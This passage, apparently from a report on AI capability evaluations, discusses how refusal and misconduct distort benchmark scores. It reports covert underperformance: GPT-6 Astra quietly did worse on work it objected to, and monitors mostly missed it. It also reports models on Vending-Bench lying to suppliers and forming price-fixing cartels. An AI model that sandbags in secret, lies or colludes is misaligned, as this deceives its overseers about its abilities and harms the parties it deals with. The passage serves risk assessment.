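The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. But Astra did not refuse openly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what it was doing. Someone who saw only the results would have underestimated Astra's ability at this kind of programming.

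A puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi gives a model no obvious ethical reason to hold back. That makes the score a cleaner measure of ability, but it can't show how the model will behave when it objects to a task. Mistaking unwillingness for inability is most serious in tests of dangerous skills, where a low score could reflect either.

A model's willingness to misbehave can also raise its score. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but made less money. This was partly because other agents could exploit it more easily, not only because it was more honest. The pattern reversed in June, when Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a model that lied to a supplier and, in other simulations, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. In September, Opus 5.5 considered colluding with its rivals about thirty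 times and decided against it each time, although it still lied to suppliers.

A model can score highly without misconduct. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance of any model on Vending-Bench 2, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. But a risk assessor who records only balances could miss large differences in what two models with equal balances would do for money. The assessor would also miss that a model that refuses to collude has shown it can recognise the opportunity.
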